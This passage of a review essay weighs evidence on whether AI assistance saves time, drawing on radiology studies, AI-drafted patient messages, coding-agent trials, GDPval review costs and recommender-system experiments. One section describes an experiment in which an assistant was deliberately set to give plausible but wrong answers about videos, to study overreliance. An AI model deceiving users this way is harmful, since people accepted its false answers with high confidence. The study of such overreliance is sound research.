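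The combined figure is probably misleading. Before AI, a chest report took about six minutes at Changgung and nine at Anzhen. Changgung supplied 79% of the chest scans from before the launch, while Anzhen supplied 75% of those from after it. Even if AI had made no difference at either hospital, this shift alone would have lengthened the average chest report by about 1.7 minutes. The researchers adjusted for general differences between the hospitals, but that doesn't account for chest scans being quicker than other scans at Changgung and slower at Anzhen.

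Liu, Wu and colleagues think that radiologists need time to learn how to use the AI, and Anzhen's results fit this. However, the study has long-term figures from only one hospital, so it can't separate learning from other differences, such as Anzhen's more experienced staff. It also excluded drafts that took less than half a minute, 3.2% of the original records, as likely system errors, but some of those could have been drafts that a radiologist accepted on sight. The times cover only the junior radiologist's draft, not the senior colleague's review that follows. The group's earlier work found that accuracy after this review remained stable.

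### Scans that AI flags and scans it clears

Average reading time over all scans can hide opposite effects. *How does artificial intelligence in radiology improve efficiency and health outcomes?*, a review of earlier work, cites research in which older detection software made readers faster on normal scans and slightly slower on abnormal ones. Readers can finish sooner when the software marks nothing, but they have to check every mark it makes.

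*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in German breast screening, the median reading time was 16 seconds for scans that AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds for those it had left unclassified, and 99 seconds for "safety net" scans, on which the software had warned of a possible cancer. These figures don't show how much time AI saved, because the researchers couldn't time the control group and scans that AI tags as normal are probably easier to read anyway.

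*Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* describes a Singapore experiment that compared reading scans with and without AI. AI saved an average of 18.0 seconds on scans without cancer, but only 11.1 seconds on scans with it.

Reading cleared scans quickly is risky if AI has missed a cancer, just as the medical students' quick work was risky when the software had missed a dangerous medicine. But researchers in the German study calculated that if nobody had read the scans tagged as normal, which were 56.7% of the total, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. Hurrying over the cleared scans therefore seems unlikely to have cancelled the benefit of AI, at least in that programme.

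When AI also drafts the report, it can save time even though people have to check it. In *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), radiologists took about 5.5 minutes to report an abnormal X-ray by hand and 2.5 minutes with an AI draft, even though they still confirmed every finding. AI made almost no difference on normal X-rays, which need less writing because hospital systems already supply a standard normal report.

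According to *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), radiologists agreed with 97.2% of an AI's negative results for blood clots in the lungs but only 84.1% of its positive ones. This difference alone isn't evidence of automation bias, because most of the negative results may have been right.

On the positive scans, radiologists who moved the cursor over the AI's result finished their reports in an average of 30.1 minutes, compared with 52.1 minutes when they didn't. The median saving was only 1.4 minutes, and in a quarter of the comparisons, reports took at least 3.1 minutes longer when radiologists looked at the result. A few very long cases probably produced most of the difference in the averages. Radiologists also chose when to look, so the AI may not have caused even the small median saving.

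Hospitals also use AI flags to decide which scans doctors read first, which affects how long scans wait rather than how doctors read them. In one study listed by Wenderott and colleagues, the average wait for outpatients' scans with suspected brain bleeds fell from more than 11 hours to 70 minutes. But a shorter wait at one stage doesn't always mean the patient reaches the next stage sooner. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays, found that the median wait for a follow-up CT scan was 53 days whether or not flagged X-rays were read first.

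### Experiments in which AI slowed doctors down

The clearest slowdown appeared in a Lausanne study, *Assessing workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection* (Di Noto, Jankowski and colleagues, 2025). Two radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in the brain's arteries, on 100 patients' scans. Each read every scan twice, once with AI and once without, about 40 days apart, while an observer timed them with a stopwatch. The AI marked possible aneurysms on a second copy of the scan.

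| Reader | Median time alone | Median time with AI | Aneurysms found alone | Aneurysms found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 107 s | 122 s | 78% | 83% |
| Senior | 89 s | 103 s | 87% | 87% |

Both slowdowns were statistically significant, but the junior radiologist's small gain in accuracy was not. Di Noto and colleagues attribute the slowdowns to the extra image and the AI's false alarms, which averaged 1.62 per scan. If the false alarms accounted for the whole delay, each would have taken about nine seconds to dismiss. The AI alone found 74% of the aneurysms, fewer than either radiologist found unaided, so they had little to gain from checking its output.

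A different experiment on the same task had the opposite result. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, AI cut the mean reading time from 179 seconds to 136 and raised the share of aneurysms found from 88% to 97%. Among the least experienced readers, that share rose from 69% to 100%. But the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 81% to 66%. This drop could be due to chance, but it is also what automation bias would produce. Reading times for aneurysms therefore depend heavily on the AI, its display and the readers, so one hospital's result may not apply at another.

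In Seoul, Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues ran a randomised trial in which ten chest radiologists read CT scans from 911 people having routine health checks. Yee reports in *AI boosts lung nodule detection but doesn't reduce interpretation time* that reading a scan took 187 seconds with AI and 172 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Radiologists found nodules in 52.9% of people with AI and 32.6% without, and recommended a follow-up scan for 15.3% with AI and 7.4% without.

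Some of the time AI saved on searching may therefore have been spent describing what it found. The additional findings may be valuable, but the trial hasn't shown this yet, because nobody in either group had been diagnosed with lung cancer after about seven months. The follow-up scans will also take radiologists' time, which isn't included in the 187 seconds.

In Munich, five radiologists read X-rays from 1,200 patients without AI and with each of four commercial systems. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that three of the five read each case 6 to 17 seconds faster with AI. None of the systems consistently improved accuracy, and several combinations of reader and system produced more false alarms. Four of the five readers nevertheless felt more confident with AI.

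*Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a newer meta-analysis limited to lung nodules on CT, gives less reason to expect faster reading than the 27.2% figure from 2024. Readers took longer when AI results arrived after their own reading, but the difference was not significant. There was also no significant difference in time when the results appeared during the reading. Readers found more nodules in both cases, but four of the five studies that counted false alarms per scan reported an increase.

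### What goes with faster and slower reading

Most of these studies differ in too many ways to isolate the cause of a difference in speed. An experiment with liver scans is more informative because six radiologists did two versions of a similar task. *Evaluation of the performance of radiologists assisted by AI* reports that AI cut their median time from 38 seconds to 30 when they had to report every abnormal spot, and from 18 seconds to 17 when they had to report only spots that might be cancer. Both differences were statistically significant, but AI saved much more time when the radiologists had more spots to report.

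The table sets out the conditions that went with faster or slower reading in these studies.

| Condition | Reading time with AI | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AI draws outlines that a person would otherwise draw by hand | Much shorter | Consistent, but from few and mostly weak studies |
| The reader has to list many findings | Shorter | One experiment with a direct comparison |
| The scan is normal and AI marks nothing | Usually shorter | Several studies, few of which separate AI's effect from easier scans |
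| AI results appear only after a full reading | Longer | Strong, because the reader does all the original work first |
| AI raises many false alarms | Longer | One experiment with two readers |
| AI looks for something other than the doctor's main concern | Slightly longer | One before-and-after comparison |

Experience doesn't predict who saves the most time. In Rotterdam it was the specialists, while in Singapore it was the most junior doctors, who saved 19.7 seconds per scan compared with 10.4 for consultants. Savings also vary between individuals. In *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, the median time for all readings combined fell from 6.0 seconds to 3.0, with no significant change in accuracy. But one of the six readers went from 9 seconds to 3, and two readers' times hardly changed.

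AI can save more time by removing whole readings than by speeding them up. *Updates in Lung Cancer Screening* describes a simulation of several ways to use AI on CT scans. The average reading time fell, from 164 seconds to 143, only when radiologists skipped every scan that AI had cleared. Nobody checks the skipped scans, so any cancer that AI misses on them becomes an escaped error.

Breast screening programmes in which two people read each scan can replace one reader with AI and keep the other as a check. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested this at two centres and found that it halved the number of human readings. But cases that needed arbitration, in which further readers decide whether to recall the patient, rose by 142% at one centre and 22% at the other. If an arbitration takes five times as long as a reading, these counts imply a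 time saving of about a third at each centre. The paper's own estimates are higher, at 36% and 44%. The saving may also be uneven across staff, since the people who arbitrate may not be the ones whose readings AI replaced.

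## Evidence from drafts, code and other long outputs

A reader can take in a mark on a scan at a glance, even if confirming it takes longer, but just reading a letter, a report or several hundred lines of code can take many minutes. An AI model writes such text in seconds, but this saves less time than it seems to, because an error could be in any sentence. The person checking the text has to read all of it and also notice anything it leaves out.

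The time a person spends on a task with such an assistant has four parts:

time with the assistant = prompting + waiting + checking + repairing.

Prompting means telling the assistant what to produce, and repairing means correcting or redoing whatever is wrong. A faster model reduces waiting time and a more accurate one reduces repairs, but the person still has just as much text to read.

Suppose the pharmacist takes six minutes to write a letter to a patient. If a draft is ready when she opens the record, she might read it in one minute and fix a sentence in another, which saves her four minutes. If the draft also cites five old test results that she wouldn't have mentioned, and each takes a minute to look up, the letter takes her seven minutes.

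### Drafted replies to patients

In 2023, hospitals began testing AI that drafts a reply to each patient's message before staff open the message. Staff spend no time prompting or waiting, so whether the drafts save time depends on how long staff take to read and edit them.

The first results, published in 2024, were discouraging. In a randomised study at UC San Diego Health, doctors who received drafts spent more time reading and replied no faster. At Stanford Health Care, 162 clinicians had access to drafts for five weeks. Among the 138 who sent replies both before and during the pilot, the average reply took about 12 seconds longer with drafts available. The increase could be due to chance, but a large time saving is unlikely, since a rough 95% interval runs from 6 seconds faster to 29 seconds slower. However, the clinicians used only a fifth of the drafts offered, so the average over all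 their replies could hide a saving on the few that began with a draft.

The Stanford clinicians nevertheless felt less burdened. Their average score on a workload questionnaire adapted from the NASA-TLX fell from 61 to 47 out of 100. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing from scratch, even if it takes as long. But only 73 people completed both surveys and the pilot had no comparison group, so the improvement may partly reflect who chose to answer.

 

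A longer study in New York did find faster replies. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 health professionals from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff used 19.4% of the drafts, and better instructions to the AI raised the share from 12% to 20%. According to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*, replies that began with a draft took a median of 331 seconds, about 7% less than the 355 seconds for replies written from scratch. Staff chose which drafts to use and probably picked the better ones, so a typical draft might save less.

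Unused drafts can also take up staff time. The software wrote a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a patient's message and reviewing the draft takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. The researchers couldn't tell how often staff read the drafts they didn't use.

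Reading a small share of the unused drafts would cancel the time saved. Suppose a patient's message takes 30 seconds to read, so that reviewing the draft takes another 41 seconds. If staff used drafts for 19 of every 100 messages, they saved about 7.6 minutes, and reading just 11 or 12 of the 81 unused drafts would cancel that saving. If the 19.4% counts only messages that received a reply, staff used about four drafts per 100 messages, and reading three unused ones would more than cancel the saving. The researchers therefore suggest drafting replies only to certain kinds of message.

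### How much editing a draft needs

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) compared AI drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages. Their software estimates how much of a draft the clinician would delete and how much of her own reply she would have to add.

Three small AI models with minimal instructions did poorly at drafting replies to one set of 300 real messages. On average, only 7% of a draft matched the clinician's actual reply, and the matching parts covered 26% of that reply. To edit the draft into that reply, the clinician would have to delete 93% of it and write about three quarters of the message. Training the models on examples of better and worse replies raised the matching share of the draft to 13% but lowered coverage of the clinician's reply to 18%, so clinicians would have less to delete but more to write.

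These figures probably overstate the work, because a clinician may be happy to send a sentence she wouldn't have written herself. They also measure text rather than editing time, which the team has yet to study, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, guesses that a draft helps substantially only if doctors edit less than 30% of it, and that editing 75% may take longer than writing from scratch.

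In one of Dartmouth's examples, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote in about constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require changes to her diet. A doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant. Someone who checked only the statements in the draft could have found them reasonable and never thought to ask about pregnancy, which would be an omission error.

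Even a draft that needs little editing may not save time. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which three doctors reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on patients with chronic diseases. Charts of the patient's data appeared beside the text to make checking easier. The doctors changed an average of 8.3% of the content, far below Burdick's 30%. But they rated the time and effort saved at 4.79 on a ten-point scale, where 5 meant no different from writing the report by hand.

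The researchers attribute this to doctors remaining responsible for the whole report, so that they read all of it however good the draft is. That is plausible, especially as 22 of the 24 cases were urgent or needed attention. But the doctors estimated the time saved instead of measuring it, and they disagreed, with average ratings of 4.00, 5.00 and 5.38.

### Coding assistants up to early 2025

Programmers can check some AI output by running it, but they still spend a lot of time on checks. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Mozannar and colleagues of 21 programmers using Copilot, an assistant that suggests code. The programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing. On average, they spent 22.4% of the time thinking about and verifying suggestions, and they did some of the checking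 after accepting the code.

Making every check instant would therefore have shortened the average session by at most 22.4%. This figure isn't the net time Copilot added, because programmers also spend time thinking about code and testing it when they work without Copilot. Measuring the net time requires comparing sessions with and without it.

METR ran the best-known experiment of this kind in early 2025. As *IACDM* (2026) recounts, 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. They may have mistaken less effort for less time, and clinicians who find drafts less tiring but no quicker could make the same mistake.

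*Counting the Bandages* reanalyses the trial's public data and finds that the size of the slowdown is uncertain. The typical task took 19% longer, while total hours rose by 24%. The two figures differ because they use different averages. The increase in hours is 34% without an adjustment for tasks in the AI condition being longer to begin with. Because the trial had only 16 developers, the margin of error also depends on the method. METR's 95% interval for the typical task runs from 2% to 39% slower, but a method better suited to small groups gives an interval from 0.2% faster to 41.6% slower.

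AI could have slowed the developers down on average without slowing down every task. The developers did each task only once, so the data are consistent with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

The trial also measured how long developers spent fixing code after colleagues had reviewed it, which gives some indication of the errors the developers had missed. They spent an average of 14.9 minutes when AI had been allowed and 9.7 minutes when it hadn't. Insufficient checking would produce a difference like this, but this one could easily be due to chance.

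### Coding agents since then

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and may not apply to current tools. Developers have since moved to coding agents, which can carry out a whole task with little supervision. In February 2026, METR (2026) published results from a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more). Newly recruited developers took 4% less time (95% interval from 15% less to 9% more).

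Both results are consistent with AI having no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, so the experiment missed many of the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. A cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 may also have discouraged people from taking part.

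Agents also make it harder to define how long a task takes. Some developers worked on something else while an agent was running, and had trouble saying how long the original task had taken them. A person loses little time by waiting if she can do other work, although she may then need a moment to remember what she asked for.

Other methods give much larger estimates. In a May 2026 survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown in its first trial. The trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates, although it measured speed rather than value and covered different people.

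To avoid relying on memory, METR (2026) analysed 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' sessions with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long the same work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing this estimate by the time staff actually spent gave time-savings factors of about 1.5 to 13. METR treats these as a soft upper limit on the real gain, partly because staff used the agent for some work they wouldn't otherwise have done.

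The method also misses some of the time people spend checking. It divides the day into ten-minute windows and counts only those in which the person sent the agent at least one message. If someone spent half an hour reading the agent's code without sending a message, the method could leave out most of that time. The resulting factor would be highest for tasks with long outputs, where checking matters most.

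A newer experiment, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026), gave everyone the same task, so participants couldn't hold back tasks they would rather do with AI. They had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those randomly assigned to the newer model Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Both groups had AI, so the result doesn't show how either compares with people working alone. The task is also unusually easy to check, because running the program shows how fast it is.

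Even when agents speed up programmers, some of the checking may move to their colleagues. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used records up to March 2026 to study 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted agents, the number of pull requests (batches of code submitted for review) rose by 23%. But reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code.

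The firms didn't complete significantly more software tasks or projects, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 12%. Firms chose when to adopt agents, so other changes could have affected the results. Still, a bottleneck in review would explain why they produced much more code but finished little more software.

The later evidence suggests that current agents speed up experienced programmers, but it is much less certain how much time a whole team saves once colleagues have reviewed the code.

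### Reviewing professional work

*Counting the Bandages* examines GDPval, OpenAI's set of professional tasks for testing AI models, which gives a rare separate figure for review time. An expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task by hand, while GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes, making it roughly 90 times faster. OpenAI's announcement accordingly described leading models as about 100 times faster than experts. But an expert takes 109 minutes to review the output.

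Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's own 39% of the time. If the expert reviews every output and redoes the other 61% from scratch, the average time is

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

which is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone. If she instead asks for a new draft each time until one is good enough, she spends 113.5 minutes per attempt and needs an average of 1 ÷ 0.39 attempts. That comes to 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39.

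GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models do better work. The table shows the effect of more drafts being good enough to use, assuming drafting and review times stay the same and the expert redoes any unusable drafts by hand.

| Drafts good enough to use | Average time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 437 min | 0.93 |
| 39% (GPT-5) | 360 min | 1.12 |
| 60% | 275 min | 1.47 |
| 80% | 194 min | 2.08 |
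| 95% | 134 min | 3.02 |
| 100% | 113.5 min | 3.56 |

When fewer than about 28% of drafts are good enough, the assistant adds more time than it saves. Even a perfect model would make the expert at most 3.56 times as fast if she still spent 109 minutes on each review. When 95% of drafts are good enough, she is 3.0 times as fast. Perfecting the model would raise that only to 3.6, while halving the review time would raise it to 5.1.

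The calculation is rough. It uses the time graders took to estimate how long an ordinary review takes, and it assumes that reviewers catch every bad draft. It also counts a draft as usable only if graders preferred it to the expert's work, and assumes that fixing a bad draft takes as long as starting again. Relaxing those last two assumptions would bring GPT-5's speed-up closer to the 3.56 limit.

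An expert could skip the review if she trusted the model enough, but current models don't justify that trust for all professional work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. The tasks aren't from GDPval, so the result can't fill in a row of the table.

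An older experiment with management consultants shows what can happen when people review AI output too little. Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose a task that looked ordinary but that GPT-4 handled badly. According to *Counting the Bandages*, consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those given GPT-4 and some guidance on prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60.0% of the time. They saved 11.5 minutes but made about 25 more errors per 100 tasks, so GPT-4 was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to fix.

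Checking can also take longer when the assistant doesn't supply the right evidence. Hugie and colleagues watched ten biologists use an AI agent, Claude Science, to analyse their own tissue images. To check whether the agent had outlined the cells correctly, a biologist needs to move around the image and compare the outlines with the cells underneath. The agent produced 75 charts and pictures across the ten sessions, and none was interactive.

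Four of the biologists opened their data in a separate image viewer, 17 times in all. One of them didn't get a working view until 24 minutes after the first failed attempt. In a study that recorded only total time, those 24 minutes would look like slow analysis, although the biologist spent them trying to get the data to display.

### A deceptive assistant

Most of these studies didn't control when the AI made mistakes, so they can't compare times for right and wrong outputs. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) did control this. They asked 917 people questions about news and history that could be answered from short videos (under a minute) or longer ones (one to five minutes). Some people had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed the videos.

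Participants answered three rounds of three questions. For one group, the assistant was helpful in the first two rounds, then gave plausible but wrong answers in the third. The table shows how much faster or slower people with an assistant were in the third round than people without one.

| Videos | Helpful assistant | Deceptive assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 15.1% faster | 1.5% slower |
| Long | 37.1% faster | 24.1% faster |

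The deceptive assistant eliminated the time saving for short videos. With long videos, people kept about two thirds of it, but largely by accepting wrong answers. They answered 60% of the long-video questions without watching the relevant part, compared with 45% for short videos, and only about a fifth of those answers were right. Their confidence stayed at around 4.5 out of 5, similar to that of the other groups.

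Møller and colleagues suggest that some people grew suspicious and spent extra time checking. For short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part on 7.9% of questions with the helpful assistant and 15.7% with the deceptive one. For long videos, the share rose from 9.9% to 13.8%. The increase may have been larger for short videos because they are quicker to check.

The extra viewing may not account for all of the lost time. Eight more checks per 100 questions is about one extra check for every four people in a round. Each video lasts less than a minute, so watching it once per extra check would add only about 14 seconds to the average round. The lost time saving was roughly 50 seconds per round, given that nearly everyone averaged at least five minutes. People may also have replayed the videos, asked the assistant more questions or hesitated over their answers.

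### Which studies can isolate checking

Few of these studies separate time spent checking from time spent prompting, waiting or repairing. The table shows what each one timed.

| Study | What it timed | Can it isolate checking? |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford's patient messages | Reading before a reply, then writing it | Partly, but reading the draft is mixed with reading the message |
| New York's patient messages | The whole reply | No, the cost of review is a separate estimate |
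| Mozannar and colleagues | Activities that programmers labelled afterwards | Yes, though thinking and verifying are combined |
| METR's 2025 trial | The whole task, and fixes after review | Not from these times, but later repairs are separate |
| METR's transcripts | Ten-minute windows with a typed message | No, and long silent checks can go uncounted |
| Chen and Stratton | Colleagues' reviews of code | Yes for colleagues, but not for the programmer's own checks |
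| GDPval | Drafting by AI, review, and work by hand | Yes, but the time for repairs is an assumption |
| Møller and colleagues | Whole rounds, with a log of viewing | Partly, since the log shows who checked but the published times cover whole rounds |

The right fix for an organisation depends on how the time is lost. If programmers lose most of their time waiting, a faster model or a second task to work on would help. If they lose it repairing the model's output, they need a more accurate model or clearer instructions to it. These fixes would do little for the clinician who has to read a draft for every message, or for the biologist who can't get the agent to show her the cells.

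## Evidence from product and film recommendations

The only way to fully test a film recommendation is to watch the film. Because the choice depends on taste, people can't look up a correct answer, so they check by looking at alternatives, reading reviews, or asking themselves whether the suggestion suits them.

How much a person can learn by checking a recommendation depends on the product. *Explaining the user experience of recommender systems* (Knijnenburg, Willemsen and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes search products, whose attributes a buyer can look up, from experience products, whose quality is hard to judge before buying. A kettle is mostly a search product. People choosing an experience product, such as a film, tend to rely more on recommendations and other outside opinions.

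Some mistakes also have worse consequences than others. Someone who dislikes a film can switch it off after ten minutes, so twenty minutes of reading reviews may waste more time than a bad choice would. A buyer may keep a bad kettle for years, which justifies more comparison.

### Counting mistakes without a right answer

Researchers have found two ways to identify a bad choice in matters of taste. One is to include a product that nobody has a reason to prefer, such as a kettle that is identical to another on the list but costs more. The other is a switching task, in which people choose with the recommender's help, then review all the products and may change their choice. A switch suggests that the first choice wasn't the best for that person, though they may just have had second thoughts.

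Häubl and Trifts (2000), in *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, used both methods in a simulated online store. Shoppers told the recommender how much each product feature mattered and what minimum they would accept, and it listed the products that fitted best. Shoppers who used it searched for less product information, seriously considered fewer but better products, and made better final choices. A second tool, which arranged products side by side in a table, also led people to consider fewer and better products and improved some measures of the final choice.

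These shoppers lost nothing by looking up less information, because the recommender had already screened out products that didn't meet their stated wishes. In a hospital study, the same behavior would be a warning sign. Whether it is safe to look up less depends on how good the recommendations are, which a shopper often can't tell.

### Following inferior recommendations

Banker and Khetani (2019), in *Algorithm Overdependence*, tested the effect of bad recommendations. In their first experiment, 157 students chose one of six portable chargers. Two were inferior copies of two others, identical except that they cost more or held less charge. Most of the students first answered questions about their habits, supposedly so that the system could tailor its advice. In fact, it recommended either the inferior chargers or the better ones at random.

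When the system recommended the inferior chargers, 49% of students chose one, even though the prices and capacities were on the screen. Only 9.1% chose one when the system recommended nothing, and 8.3% did when it recommended the better chargers.

In a later experiment, 533 online workers saw either two or nine features of each charger. They took an average of 42 seconds with two features and 80 seconds with nine, probably because they had more to read. Despite the extra time, inferior recommendations misled both groups at similar rates. Overall, 45% chose an inferior charger when the system recommended it, compared with 6.3% when there was no recommendation.

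This result is hard to explain if people follow machines to save effort. In the maze experiments, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the errors were easy to see. Comparing two chargers on two features takes seconds, yet many people apparently didn't do it or ignored what they found. A defender of the rational account could reply that the purchases were imaginary, or that shoppers might reasonably suspect the system used information missing from the list.

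The first reply is weaker against an experiment on headphones, because two of the 143 participants, picked at random, received the pair they had chosen. When the system recommended an inferior pair, 32% chose that pair, but only 2.9% chose an inferior pair when the system recommended the better one. Among participants who had made a choice before seeing any advice, the share choosing the better pair fell from 77% to 60% after an inferior recommendation. Some people therefore gave up the better pair even though they had compared the headphones themselves.

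Knowing their own preferences may help people resist poor recommendations. In another experiment by Banker and Khetani, 120 students imagined choosing a treatment for an injured muscle, and about half of them first practised by choosing between every possible pair of treatments. When the recommender was described as highly developed, 21% of the students who hadn't practised chose the treatment that the researchers considered inferior, compared with 3% of those who had. The evidence is weak because the overall pattern fell just short of statistical significance. In addition, the treatment considered inferior was a visit to a physiotherapist, which some patients could sensibly prefer to a cheaper visit to a doctor.

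Banker and Khetani also had some shoppers read an article about false information online. On a suspicious-looking website, 18% of those who had read the article chose an inferior charger, compared with 35% of those who hadn't. The article made no significant difference on an ordinary-looking site, so it seems to have worked only when people already had a reason for doubt.

### Long lists of good options

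Good recommendations can also make choosing harder. Choice overload is the finding that people sometimes choose less readily, or are less happy with their choice, when they have more options. UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers* describes the best-known example, in which a grocery table with 24 jams attracted more shoppers than a table with six but sold less jam. A recommender reduces a huge catalogue to a short list, which should help. But it also removes the poor options, which are the easiest to reject, and the remaining ones may be hard to tell apart.

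Knijnenburg and colleagues include an experiment on choice overload in film recommendations, which Bollen and colleagues first published in 2010. The experiment compared lists of different lengths and quality. People could be equally satisfied with their choice from different lists, because the difficulty of choosing offset the appeal of having more good films.

In another experiment by Knijnenburg and colleagues, people chose one film from a list of ten. Other things being equal, the better people thought a list matched their taste, the harder they found it to choose. But a recommender can still make choosing easier overall. People had the most difficulty with a list of the most popular films that was neither personalised nor varied by genre. Either personalising the list or varying its genres made the choice easier, although people didn't perceive the varied lists as more diverse.

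*Report from Dagstuhl Seminar 23031* (2023) describes an experiment that recorded the effort directly. The screen showed only film titles, and people had to move the mouse over a title to see the poster and other details, so the experimenters could count the films they inspected. People put more effort into a list of 20 films than into a list of five, found the choice harder and were less satisfied. In questionnaires described in *Information, entropy and the paradox of choice* (2024), people also reported more overload and confusion as the number of options rose from 4 to 24.

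The largest test took place on the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba. In *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*, Long, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied 1.6 million shoppers who had asked a seller about a product but hadn't bought it within five minutes. Each received a message showing that product, either alone or followed by one, two or three similar ones. Purchases were highest with two products and fell with three or four.

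Up to 64% of this fall came from people who never clicked on any of the products. Shoppers who ignore the message have no decision time to record, so average decision times leave them out. Suppose ten shoppers are shown two products, and all ten click and take two minutes to decide. If showing them four products instead leads three of them not to click, and the other seven still take two minutes, the average decision time stays the same.

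The fall was larger for expensive products and on working days, and smaller for clothing and accessories. Long and colleagues suggest that people expect to regret a wrong choice and avoid the work of ruling one out. This explanation is a guess, because the experiment recorded clicks and purchases rather than feelings. The participants also already had one product in mind, so two may not be the best number for someone who is only starting to look.

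Overload may be weaker when the suggestions come from an AI assistant. *Decisions with ChatGPT* reports five studies of the chatbot's recommendations, in which people tended to respond well even to 60 options but reacted differently to long lists from a human adviser. If people assume that the assistant has already compared the options, they may feel no need to do so themselves, which makes a favourable response to 60 options poor evidence that anyone looked through them.

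### Using a recommender alongside one's own search

Some experiments let people choose between a recommender and their own browsing. In *Knowledge Complacency and Decision Support Systems*, Rodriguez, Schaffer and colleagues (2019) gave 526 people 12 minutes to list up to seven films they wanted to watch. They could freely use a film browser or a recommender, which appeared side by side with identical controls. Some versions of the recommender explained their suggestions, some let people filter them, and some contained deliberate errors.

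People were much more likely to use the recommender when they could filter its suggestions. The paper doesn't report how they split the 12 minutes between the recommender and browsing, so it's unclear whether the extra use replaced browsing. That split would be more informative than total time, which the limit capped for everyone.

Rodriguez and colleagues measured what people learned by asking them eight questions about films in general, such as which genre had the highest average audience rating, before and after the task. The average score fell from 3.6 correct answers to 3.4. The recommender with filters lowered the final score by about half a standard deviation compared with the plain one. The researchers suggest that a horror fan who is shown mostly horror films may come to think that horror is the most highly rated genre.

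The overall drop is small, and people can enjoy a film without knowing average ratings. But they check a recommendation partly against what they know of the alternatives, and if much of that knowledge comes from the recommender, the check is less independent than it seems.

A recommender can also influence people through what it leaves out. In an analysis of online shopping from CEPR, a network of economists, recommending a product made shoppers more likely to consider it but had no further effect on which of the considered products they chose. A shopper who spends ten minutes comparing five recommended kettles may still miss a better one that wasn't on the list. This mistake resembles an omission error, and spending more time on the same list won't correct it.

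Banker and Khetani's results suggest the opposite, since their recommendations changed choices between products that everyone could see. Their participants believed the system had analysed their personal answers, whereas a shopper may see a prominently placed product as just another option. That could explain the difference, though the studies also differ in many other ways.

### What a long decision can mean

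A shopper who used to choose a kettle in six minutes might take ten with a recommender. She may doubt the recommendation, be checking it against other kettles, be stuck between two she likes, or be enjoying herself. A hospital hopes that fewer errors will make up for a pharmacist's extra minutes, but a person browsing for a film may see the browsing as part of the evening.

Less viewing time is just as ambiguous, since it can mean that users have lost interest or that they are finding what they like sooner. In a trial of a video service, Knijnenburg and colleagues found that users who rated the system as more effective spent less time viewing and watched fewer clips. But people with personalised recommendations watched more clips from beginning to end than people with random ones. The researchers concluded that satisfied users browsed less because they needed to sample fewer clips to find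 one they liked. A company that judged its recommender by total viewing time could have rejected the better system.

The remedy is to time the search separately from the enjoyment of whatever the person chose, and to record what happens during the search. These measures could help to separate the four explanations:

| Reason for a longer search | What the log might show | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
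| Doubt | Long pauses on the recommended item, with little else opened | How confident are you in this recommendation? |
| Checking | Reviews or products outside the list, opened before the choice | What did you compare it with? |
| Several good options | Repeated moves between the same few items | How good was the list, and how hard was it to choose? |
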